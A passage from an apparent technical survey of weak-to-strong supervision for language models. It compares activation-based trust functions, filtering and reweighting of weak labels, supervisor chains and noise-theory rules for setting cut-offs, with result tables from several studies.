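| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 27.4 | 28.4 |

Recovery was 89 to 92 per cent with the trust function and 72 to 85 per cent with naive training. The trust function raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.4 points. The naive baseline was stronger than usual because it sampled problems according to how often the model solved others of similar difficulty, which also requires gold labels.

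GRPO is a likely reason that labels with a purity of only about 0.7 work so well. When a label is wrong and none of the student's solutions matches it, they all earn the same reward, so the problem has almost no effect on training.

An existing reward model can also predict which weak labels are correct, if it is good enough. When Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model built to judge mathematical solutions, ranked the labels, the Qwen3-4B student scored 23.3 per cent, slightly higher than with the trust function or gold labels. The Qwen3-8B student supervised by Qwen3-4B scored 27.5 per cent with the same reward model, slightly lower than with the trust function.

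Qwen models also raise a problem of interpretation, because their mathematics scores can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a Llama student, which is much less prone to this. Gemma3-1B supplied the labels, and the trust function trained on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, before scoring labels on MATH. (One of the paper's tables lists different datasets for this run.)

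The Llama student started at 45.8 per cent. Training on the unfiltered weak labels lowered its score to 43.0, and filtering them by confidence lowered it to 41.3. Trust filtering raised it to 51.1, close to the 51.7 reached with gold labels. This is stronger evidence for trust filtering than the Qwen results, because the unfiltered labels made the student worse and trust filtering still achieved about nine tenths of the gain from gold labels.

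### Results in chess

Uzunoğlu and colleagues first trained each supervisor on 10,000 chess puzzles with gold labels, because models without this training often failed to produce a valid move. After the training, OLMo2-1B solved 28.5 per cent of test puzzles and Qwen3-0.6B solved 6.9 per cent. Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles.

| Student | Naive | Supervisor confidence | Trust score | Gold |
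|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 34.7 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 37.0 | 39.9 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Four of the five Qwen3 students did better when trained on trust-filtered labels than on gold ones. This seems to be partly because the filter picks easier puzzles and some moves the dataset counts as wrong are strong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues controlled for both factors and found that they explain only some of the gain. They also found that the selected puzzles change the student's parameters in more similar directions, which may make training more efficient.

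The OLMo2 results are much less encouraging. The trust function's purity with the OLMo2 supervisor was 0.93, yet OLMo2-13B reached only 41.5 per cent, against 54.5 with gold labels. The shortfall grew with student size, from 0.3 points for the smallest to 13 for the largest. One plausible reason is that the filter keeps puzzles a small model can already solve, and a large student has less to learn from those. It is unclear why the Qwen3 students were not affected in the same way.

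If Qwen3-0.6B labels about 7 per cent of puzzles correctly, a filter needs a pool of roughly 700,000 puzzles or more to yield 50,000 labels that are 95 per cent correct.

### Using each student as the next supervisor

A student that outperforms its supervisor can supply better labels for a larger student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built such a chain in chess, starting with Qwen3-0.6B as supervisor and ending with Qwen3-14B as student. At each step, the supervisor labels a pool of examples, a trust function selects which labels to use, and the next student trains on them. Activations differ between models, so each supervisor needs its own trust function.

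| Student | Naive, one step from Qwen3-0.6B | Naive, chain | Trust-filtered, one step from Qwen3-0.6B | Trust-filtered, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 30.1 | 35.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 39.1 | 44.1 | 48.2 |

The chain raised Qwen3-14B from 44.1 to 48.2 per cent, and its benefit over a single step grew with each larger student. A single step with Qwen3-8B as supervisor reached 46.1 per cent, so around half of Qwen3-14B's gain doesn't require a chain. Without filtering, the chain added only 1 point for the largest student.

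Chess suits this procedure unusually well because Lichess has enough puzzles with known solutions to train a new trust function at every step. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not try the chain on the other tasks. With fewer gold labels, the next supervisor could learn an error that the trust function missed and pass it on to all later students.

### Which activation to use

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared several inputs to the predictor on chess, with Qwen3-0.6B as supervisor. AUC rose steadily with layer depth, from 0.765 at the first of the model's 28 layers to 0.928 at the thirteenth and 0.956 at the last. The choice of token mattered more, with an AUC of 0.744 for the last token of the question, before the model had answered, and 0.770 for an average over all the tokens of the answer.

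Other researchers found the best layers nearer the middle of the model. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) got the best results from layers near the middle of each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which used a model that forecasts future events, found the strongest signal in layers 19 to 24 of 36. The AUC in those layers was already about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason.

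These studies use different tasks and models, so they don't establish a single best layer. A developer can compare several layers on held-out questions from the source dataset, which takes little compute because the trust function is small.

The trust function can work from a compressed activation. Compressing the 1,024 numbers to 256 raised the AUC on a different set of chess puzzles from 0.91 to 0.93, and compressing them to 16 gave 0.87.

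It is still uncertain whether activations reliably contain more information than the model's own confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured an AUC of 0.59 for activations in Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.62 for the model's calibrated confidence. But it used activations from just before the answer, and activations from that position also did badly in the chess comparison.

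Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite in *Correctness Is a Direction*, with an AUC of 0.693 for activations and 0.578 for answer probabilities. They withdrew much of this in their October 2026 abstract, titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, and reported that output probabilities were the better predictor on knowledge benchmarks.

### How many gold labels the method needs

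In the chess comparison, the trust function's AUC rose from 0.76 when trained on 100 gold labels to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000, and 0.96 with 50,000. A thousand gold labels are feasible to collect for many tasks, but reaching 0.96 took as many gold labels as the students had training puzzles. A developer with 50,000 gold labels for the same task could train the student on them directly, which would have been much better for OLMo2-13B.

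The method therefore makes most sense when gold labels are plentiful for one dataset but scarce for a similar one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried to remove the need for such a dataset by training a trust function on about a million of the supervisor's next-token predictions, for which the text always provides the correct answer. The resulting scores were unreliable on both further next-token predictions and multiple-choice questions.

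The developer also needs access to the supervisor's activations, which rules out human supervisors and models available only through a company's interface. The same kind of classifier can instead use the student's activations to predict when the student's own answer is right.

### Transfer to other datasets and formats

A trust function can fail when the format of the task changes. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained one on chess puzzles and applied it to multiple-choice questions, where its average AUC was 0.556, barely better than chance. Its expected calibration error was only 0.034, so a developer who checked only calibration would have missed the failure.

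*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) suggests a reason. The study trained linear classifiers on several tasks to predict whether answers were correct, and found that classifiers for different tasks relied on nearly unrelated directions in the model's activations.

A classifier can do worse on a new dataset even when the question format stays the same. Bhandari and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to judge answers right or wrong on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them on two other sets of short factual questions. AUC was 0.62 to 0.77 on new TriviaQA questions but 0.54 to 0.69 on the other sets. They suspect that the classifiers had learned shortcuts, such as answer length, that correlate with correctness in one dataset but not another.

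To remedy this, they add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the classifier to predict whether the added word is right. Correct and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, so answer length no longer helps the classifier. The resulting classifier had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.74 on the other two sets and beat the ordinary classifier in five of six comparisons. The change also meant taking the activation at a different token, which may account for some of the improvement.

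How well a correctness classifier transfers also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much such classifiers improve on always guessing the more common outcome. On new datasets, the classifier for a Llama model kept 81 per cent of this improvement on average, while those for a Gemma and a Qwen model lost all of it. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its classifiers, which used activations from the question alone, transferred better than classifiers built on a separate model's representation of the same text.

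A simple confidence measure can predict correctness better than a trained classifier when the test problems differ from the training problems only in notation. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered sums written in digits, then applied them to the same kind of sum written in words. For sums in Spanish, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities explained about 20 per cent of the variation in correctness, while neither classifier explained more than about 5 per cent.

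A small sample of gold labels from the target pool would reveal this kind of failure before any student trains on the filtered labels. Developers cannot run that check on work that people cannot judge, such as the million lines of code in Burns and colleagues' example. The gold labels would have to come from easier work, and the developer could not directly check whether the trust function still ranked labels correctly on the harder cases.

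## Dropping doubtful labels or giving them less weight

Once every weak label has a reliability score, a developer can use the scores to filter or reweight the labels. Guo and Yang directly tested both methods in 2024, in an early study. Their models had 7 to 13 billion parameters and are now old, but the two methods are easy to compare because they start from the same set of answers.

### One filter and one weighted loss

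Guo and Yang treat each reworded or reordered version of a question, with the supervisor's answer to it, as a separate training example. Their filter ranks the questions by the entropy of their answers and keeps the half with the lowest entropy. All the answers to a kept question stay in the training set, including any that disagree with the majority.

Their reweighting method works on individual answers. If an answer has a share *p* of all the answers to its question, its weight is

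weight = exp(*p*/*T*) / Σ exp(*p*′/*T*)

where the sum runs over the distinct answers to that question. *T* is a temperature, which Guo and Yang set to 0.2. A lower temperature shifts more weight to the most common answers. The training loss multiplies each example's usual penalty by its weight.

In the earlier example, the answers 2%, 5% and 10% had shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Dividing the shares by 0.2 gives 1, 2 and 2, whose exponentials are 2.718, 7.389 and 7.389. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 17.496, gives weights of 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422. The answers 5% and 10% remain tied, although at least one of them must be wrong.

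The formula also reduces the total influence of questions on which the supervisor is unsure.

| Answers to five versions | Weight of each most common answer | Weight of each other answer | Total for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.000 | none | 5.00 |
| Four and one | 0.953 | 0.047 | 3.86 |
| Three and two | 0.731 | 0.269 | 2.73 |
| Two, two and one | 0.422 | 0.155 | 1.84 |
| All different | 0.200 | none | 1.00 |

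A question with five different answers therefore keeps a fifth of the influence of a unanimous one. The filter would normally remove it.

### Results on four datasets

Asking several versions of each question also multiplies the training data, while naive training uses one answer per question. A student trained on all the versions might do better just because it saw more examples. Guo and Yang therefore ran each method twice, once on all the data it produced and once on a random sample the size of the original dataset.

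The experiments used HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage), MMLU, the commonsense part of ETHICS (judging whether behaviour is acceptable) and GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Naive | Filtered, same size | Reweighted, same size | Filtered, all | Reweighted, all | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 80.1 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 85.5 |
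| HellaSwag | Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 80.1 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 85.9 | 90.2 |
| HellaSwag | Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 80.1 | 78.6 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 86.1 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| HellaSwag | Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 89.4 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| MMLU | Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 40.4 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 48.1 | 50.9 |
| MMLU | Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 40.4 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 45.8 | 50.7 | 59.4 |
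| MMLU | Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 40.4 | 44.8 | 47.1 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 50.5 | 60.9 |
| MMLU | Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 57.9 | 58.8 | 59.4 | 59.7 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 60.9 |
| ETHICS | Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 79.0 | 67.2 | 81.3 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| ETHICS | Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 79.0 | 73.4 | 81.6 | 75.3 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 89.8 |
| ETHICS | Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 79.0 | 60.5 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 86.5 |
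| ETHICS | Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 89.4 | 66.9 | 82.9 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 5.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 11.6 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 12.6 |

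Filtering and reweighting usually beat naive training. When Llama2-7B supervised Llama3-8B on HellaSwag, accuracy rose from 78.6 per cent to 86.1 with filtering and 84.8 with reweighting. Some of this gain came from the extra data. With training sets of equal size, the gain fell from 7.5 points to 5.5 for filtering and from 6.2 points to 3.6 for reweighting.

At equal size, filtering beat reweighting on HellaSwag and ETHICS for all four model pairs, while reweighting won on MMLU for all four. The GSM8K results are weak evidence either way, because the prompt required the answer before any working and even students trained on gold labels solved at most 12.6 per cent of the problems.

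On ETHICS, Llama3-8B scored 60.5 per cent after naive training, far below its supervisor's 79.0 and the 86.5 it reached with gold labels. Filtering raised its score to 80.4 at equal size, while reweighting raised it only to 70.6. With Mistral-7B as supervisor, filtering reversed most of the drop in performance but left the student below the supervisor.

Filtering failed most clearly on MMLU with Mistral-7B as the student. Training on the full filtered set gave 45.8 per cent, compared with 50.9 for naive training. A smaller sample from the same filtered questions also gave 50.9, so losing the uncertain questions cannot fully explain the drop. The larger set may have made the student more like its supervisor, which scored only 40.4. On ETHICS, Llama2-13B also did worse with the larger filtered set. But Guo and Yang report only one figure for each setting, so either result could be due to an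 unlucky run.

The experiment lacks an important control, a student trained on all the reworded data with no filtering or weighting. The equal-size samples don't fully replace it, because they still contain shuffled answer options, while naive training used the original order. Shuffling alone could help a student that had learned to favour one position. This leaves some uncertainty about how much of the recovery on ETHICS came from removing doubtful labels.

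### What each operation does to training

Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters along the gradient, the direction that changes the loss fastest. With weights, the gradient is

gradient = Σ *w* × (gradient of one example's loss)

Dropping a label removes its effect on the student, whereas a down-weighted label still moves the student towards its answer, only less strongly. The effects of many down-weighted labels can add up if they move the student in the same direction.

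Suppose a pool contains eleven sarcastic, negative film reviews that the student cannot tell apart, and the supervisor labels ten of them positive. The loss on these reviews is lowest when the student's probability of "positive" equals the weighted share of positive labels. If the correct label has a weight of 1 and each wrong label has a weight of 0.2, the wrong labels make up 2 of the total weight of 3, so the student learns a probability of 2/3 for "positive". Dropping the ten wrong labels would move that probability towards 0.

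The result is worse if all eleven labels have a weight of 0.2, because the weights cancel out and the student settles on 10/11, as it would with no weights. Giving every example of one kind a low weight slows the student's learning about that kind but may not change the final answer. If all eleven reviews were dropped, the student would have only what it had learned about sarcasm from pretraining and other reviews.

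Weights can also lose their effect in long training runs. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and counted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights clearly affected the classifiers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images classified as dogs no longer followed the weights. A network that can fit every training example does not have to trade off one example against another, so the weights make little difference.

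*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave a theoretical account of this fading, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) observed it again. These experiments put weights on classes rather than on doubtful labels. Fine-tuning a language model also takes far fewer passes over the data (three in Guo and Yang), so weights can still matter there. Byrd and Lipton also found that penalizing large parameters preserved some of the weights' effect.

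### Evidence from preference data

A more recent comparison favours weighting. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model on human judgements of which of two chatbot answers is better, then used it to label new pairs for a larger student. The student trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

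Each label's weight is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the supervisor's probability that its preferred answer is the better one. A label with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.9, one with 0.6 has 0.2, and one with 0.5 has 0. This choice makes sense if the probabilities are calibrated, because a label then pulls the student the right way with probability *p* and the wrong way with probability 1 − *p*, so its average pull is proportional to 2*p* − 1.

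The table shows the percentage of cases in which a separate reward model preferred the student's answer to one from the student before preference training.

| Student | Data | Top 30% of labels | Top 40% of labels | All labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Harmlessness | 72.3 | 70.5 | 72.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | Helpfulness | 70.1 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | Both | 67.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmlessness | 70.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
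| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpfulness | 58.7 | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 71.3 | 70.4 | 75.2 |
| Average | | 68.5 | 67.5 | 72.3 |

Weighting did best in all six settings, beating the better filter by 0.6 to 10.6 points. Each result comes from a single run. All students also trained for five passes over their data, so those given filtered data took less than half as many training steps, which may explain part of the difference.

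The weighting formula made a large difference. When Afzali and colleagues used *p* itself as the weight, so that a label no better than a coin flip still got half weight, the Qwen student's average fell from 72.7 to 69.4.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result with labels from human annotators. It estimated how reliable each annotator was to infer the likely true preference for each pair. It then dropped the pairs inferred to be ties, which made up 29 per cent of one dataset, and weighted the rest by how strongly the reliable annotators agreed. Each student model's score is the share of its answers that a judge model preferred to those of a GPT-4 model, adjusted for length.

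With the cleaned labels and no weights, the student scored 37.5 per cent. The raw agreement weights lowered this to 35.5, and rescaling them so that no pair counted less than half raised it to 38.3. The raw weights were probably too low for split votes. They equal 1 minus the entropy of the votes in bits, so a four-to-one vote among equally reliable annotators has a weight of only 0.28. The formula 2*p* − 1 would give it 0.6.

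Most of the improvement came from cleaning the labels. Plain training on majority votes scored 35.6 per cent. Adding agreement weights without cleaning gave 35.8, and dropping the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence gave 36.1.

A developer can also drop some labels within an example and keep the rest. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) used labels from several weak supervisors to train a student to judge each step of written reasoning about gene experiments. They kept a step's label only if the supervisors agreed on it and showed similar agreement on neighbouring steps. The student trained on the remaining labels, about 62 per cent of the total, did almost as well as one trained on all of them.

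Chan and colleagues improved performance on a new type of cell by adding back labels that the supervisors disagreed on but that had reliable neighbours. In some settings, adding back even the labels that failed both tests helped. The researchers suggest that a minority of the steps with these labels were hard rather than wrongly labelled.

### Learning how much to trust each supervisor

A developer with several supervisors can weight the supervisors instead of individual labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the supervisors label data unlike their own training data, such as tissue images from another hospital. Supervisors that were about equally accurate on familiar data differed much more on the new data, so knowing which to trust mattered more.

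Their method, RAVEN, learns the weights while the student trains:

1. The developer trains several supervisors, three in the main trials, from different random starting points.
2. The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree, with equal weights.
3. It then trains on every example, using a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions as the label.
4. After each small batch, the method updates both the student and the supervisor weights to reduce the loss, keeping the sum of the weights at 1.

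A supervisor gains weight when its predictions match the student's. The agreed examples in step 2 give the student a reasonable starting point. Without them, the weights could shift to whichever supervisor happened to resemble a poor early student.

| Task | Average supervisor | Naive, one supervisor | Equal weights | Learned weights | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos, new camera sites | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
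| Tumour images, new hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, different period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

Jeon and colleagues report a 55 per cent improvement in PGR over equal weights, but average PGR rose only from 10 to 16 per cent, so most of the gap remained. The result was much better on Amazon reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, where a Llama student reached 71.1 per cent with learned weights, 68.5 with equal weights and 72.2 with gold labels.

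In the same image experiments, training only on examples where all supervisors agreed gave an average accuracy of 50.1 per cent, compared with 49.8 for using all examples with equal weights and 52.0 for RAVEN. Training with Burns and colleagues' loss, which lets a confident student override labels, gave 47.2 per cent with one supervisor, compared with 46.8 for naive training.

When Jeon and colleagues learned a separate weight for each supervisor on each example, average accuracy fell to 50.1 per cent. They attribute this to harder optimisation. One likely problem is that the method can reduce the loss on each image by picking whichever supervisor already agrees with the student, which teaches the student nothing. A single weight per supervisor cannot be adjusted image by image in this way, because it has to suit the whole dataset.

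RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without using gold labels. The theoretical explanation for this assumes that the supervisors' combined prediction resembles the best supervisor's prediction. If two of three supervisors share a mistake, the student may learn it, and training may then reduce the weight of the supervisor that was right. Li and Cai prove that, for a class of linear students, unlabelled data alone cannot in general identify the best weights.

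### When to drop and when to down-weight

Filtering is a good choice when the scores rank labels well but are poorly calibrated. It works with any training method and reduces the compute needed for training. It is safer than reweighting for long training runs, where the effect of the weights may fade, and for groups of cases where wrong labels greatly outnumber correct ones. The developer has to choose a cut-off, and the best one differed between the datasets Afzali and colleagues tried.

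Down-weighting makes more sense than dropping when most of the doubtful labels are still correct and they cover cases that the rest of the pool lacks. If 70 per cent of the labels on a rare topic are correct, dropping them all could leave the student with no examples of that topic. Down-weighting needs roughly calibrated scores, because the scores determine how much each label counts. The weights must also fall steeply enough as scores drop that many near-guesses do not outweigh the good labels.

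A developer can drop labels that are close to guesses and weight the rest. If the student already handles the hard cases well before it is trained on these labels, dropping more of them does little harm. Otherwise, even noisy examples may be worth keeping.

Neither dropping doubtful labels nor giving them less weight corrects wrong labels that have high confidence scores. A wrong label with a score of 0.95 passes a filter and keeps nearly all its weight under reweighting. Its share of the total training weight also grows as doubtful labels are removed or given less weight.

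## Deciding how much to keep

A filter needs a cut-off, the score below which the developer drops a label. A stricter cut-off usually gives higher purity but leaves the student with fewer examples. If errors are random, theory gives a rough estimate of how much purity must rise to make up for the lost examples.

### How many clean labels a noisy set is worth

Suppose a task has two possible answers and each weak label is wrong at random with probability *e*. Then *n* weak labels are worth roughly

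*n*(1 − 2*e*)²

clean ones. The rule goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. They studied a learner that has a list of *N* possible rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a version of their result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has a true error rate below ε if the number of labels is at least

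2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2*e*)²)

The factor (1 − 2*e*)² appears because random errors make good and bad rules look more alike. A rule with true error rate *r* disagrees with a share *e* + *r*(1 − 2*e*) of the labels. If *e* is 0.3, the correct rule disagrees with 30 per cent of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 10 per cent of cases disagrees with 34 per cent. The gap between them is 4 points, compared with 10 if the labels were clean. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap 2.5 times smaller takes 2.5², or 6.25, times as many labels.

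A better learning algorithm cannot avoid this penalty. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor that holds even for learners that receive their examples in quantum form.

The table applies the formula to three cut-offs on a pool of 10,000 weak labels.

| Cut-off | Labels kept | Accuracy | (1 − 2*e*)² | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
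| None | 10,000 | 70% | 0.16 | 1,600 |
| Medium | 5,000 | 85% | 0.49 | 2,450 |
| Strict | 1,600 | 95% | 0.81 | 1,296 |

The medium cut-off works best. The 5,000 labels it drops are only 55 per cent accurate, barely better than chance. The strict cut-off drops another 3,400 labels that are about 80 per cent accurate, and the higher accuracy of the remaining labels doesn't make up for losing them.

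More generally, loosening a cut-off slightly helps if 1 − 2*e* for the labels it adds is more than half the average for those already kept. For example, if the kept labels are 95 per cent accurate, adding labels helps if they are more than 72.5 per cent accurate.

Weighting can do slightly better than any cut-off. If the developer splits this pool into the same three bands and uses Afzali and colleagues' method to weight each label by 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the accuracy of its band, the pool is equivalent to about 2,590 clean labels. A well-chosen cut-off therefore loses little when errors are random.

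The best cut-off also depends on the number of possible answers. With *K* answers and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, 1 − 2*e* becomes 1 − *Ke*/(*K* − 1). For three answers this is 1 − 1.5*e*, which van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) derive as a measure of label corruption in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*. With four answers, the three rows of the table are equivalent to about 3,600, 3,200 and 1,390 clean labels, so keeping everything is best. But models' errors are often concentrated on one wrong answer, which brings the calculation closer to the two-answer case.

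### Pool size and training size

The comparison assumes a pool of fixed size. If new examples are cheap to label and training is the main expense, a strict cut-off is better, because each label it keeps is worth 0.81 clean ones instead of 0.49. It would keep 5,000 labels from a pool of 31,250 examples, and at 95 per cent accuracy these would be worth 4,050 clean ones.

Van Rooyen and Williamson developed their theory for this kind of purchasing decision. Under one of their rules, a developer multiplies each data source's cost by the square of a noise penalty and buys first from the source with the lowest result. *Learning from Data of Variable Quality* (Crammer, Kearns and Wortman, 2005) had already given algorithms for choosing which sources to use when each has its own error rate. A developer can group labels by reliability score and treat each group as a source.

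In practice, student models don't improve as smoothly as the formula implies. Uzunoğlu and colleagues varied the number of chess puzzles used to train two students and measured the percentage of test puzzles each solved.

| Training puzzles | Qwen3-1.7B, trust-filtered | Qwen3-1.7B, gold | Qwen3-4B, trust-filtered | Qwen3-4B, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
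| 10,000 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 30.2 | 28.4 |
| 25,000 | 27.4 | 23.8 | 33.5 | 38.7 |
| 50,000 | 25.4 | 23.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 |

A cut-off that left 5,000 puzzles would have been nearly useless even if every remaining label had been correct. Only one of the four students improved when the set grew from 25,000 to 50,000 puzzles, so a stricter cut-off would have done little harm in that range. Small sets may have done poorly partly because they gave the students few training steps, and the students could not at first solve any puzzles in the required format.

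### Why the formula fails for systematic errors

Angluin and Laird assume that every label has the same chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, let the error rate depend on the example's content. For each input, they measure how strongly the noisy labels favour the right answer, compared with clean labels. If errors are random and there are two possible answers, this signal strength is 1 − 2*e* for every input. It is zero for inputs where the noisy labels favour the wrong answer.

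Suppose the signal strength is above κ on all but a share *q* of cases. Zhu and colleagues prove that a student that fits the noisy labels as well as possible has an extra error of at most roughly

*q* + *C*/(κ√*n*)

where *C* depends mainly on how flexible the student is. More labels shrink the second term but have no effect on *q*. Zhu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method trained only on the noisy labels can do much better. This limit does not cover reliability scores trained on gold labels, because those use outside information.

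For example, suppose the supervisor labels 10,000 film reviews, of which 1,000 are sarcastic, and mislabels all the sarcastic ones and a random 500 of the rest. The error rate is 15 per cent, so by the formula, the pool is equivalent to 4,900 clean labels. But a student that learns to mislabel sarcasm will get about 10 per cent of reviews wrong, even with a million labels. Removing only the 500 random errors raises purity to 89.5 per cent and the formula's result to about 5,900, but the student still gets the sarcastic reviews wrong.

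Random errors set no such limit as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones. If 40 per cent of the labels on a two-answer topic are wrong at random, the student can still learn the topic, but it needs about 25 times as many labels as it would if they were all correct.

Systematic errors also make it hard to measure *e* without gold labels. When errors are random and one of the available rules is correct, the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with the labels is a good estimate of *e*. In the film example, a student that reproduced the sarcasm errors would disagree with only 5 per cent of the labels, so the developer would estimate an error rate of 5 per cent instead of 15.

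### Calibrating a cut-off on gold labels

A more reliable approach is to draw a random sample from the target pool, obtain gold labels for it and measure the error rate directly. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a rule for choosing a cut-off this way. For each candidate, the developer counts the *n* sampled examples that score at or above it and finds the share *r* of them whose weak label is wrong. The rule then adds a safety margin for chance:

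upper bound = *r* + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*))

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a random sample's average is likely to be from the true average. If the cut-off is fixed in advance, the true error rate among the kept labels is at most this bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer picks the loosest cut-off whose bound is at or below a target.

With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 2.996. If the target is 10 per cent and none of the sampled labels is wrong, the margin can be as large as 0.1, so *n* must be at least 2.996/(2 × 0.1²), or 150. If 3 per cent are wrong, the margin can be at most 0.07.

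| Observed error rate | Gold labels needed above the cut-off |
|---|---|
| 0% | 150 |
| 3% | 306 |
| 5% | 600 |
| 8% | 3,745 |

These numbers include only gold labels above the cut-off. If the cut-off keeps 16 per cent of the pool, a random sample needs about 1,900 examples to yield 306 of them.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more labels than necessary when errors are rare. An exact binomial calculation gives the same guarantee with 29 gold labels if none is wrong, because the probability of 29 correct labels in a row at a true error rate of 10 per cent is 0.9²⁹, or 0.047. If two labels are wrong, 61 are enough.

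Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested their rule on chess puzzles with 3,000 gold labels, a target error rate of 10 per cent and δ = 0.1. It chose a cut-off of 0.895, which kept 16.1 per cent of a separate pool with an error rate below the target. About 474 of the 3,000 gold-labelled puzzles scored above the cut-off. With that many labels the margin was about 0.049, so the observed error rate could be at most about 5 per cent.

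### Testing many cut-offs on one sample

The guarantee holds for a single cut-off chosen in advance, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared 3,000, one for each distinct score in the sample. Trying more cut-offs makes it more likely that one whose true error rate is above the target will pass by luck. If 100 independent tests each had a 5 per cent chance of passing wrongly, at least one would do so 99.4 per cent of the time. The real risk is lower because cut-offs tested on one sample share many labels, but choosing the loosest cut-off that passes still favours those that passed by luck.

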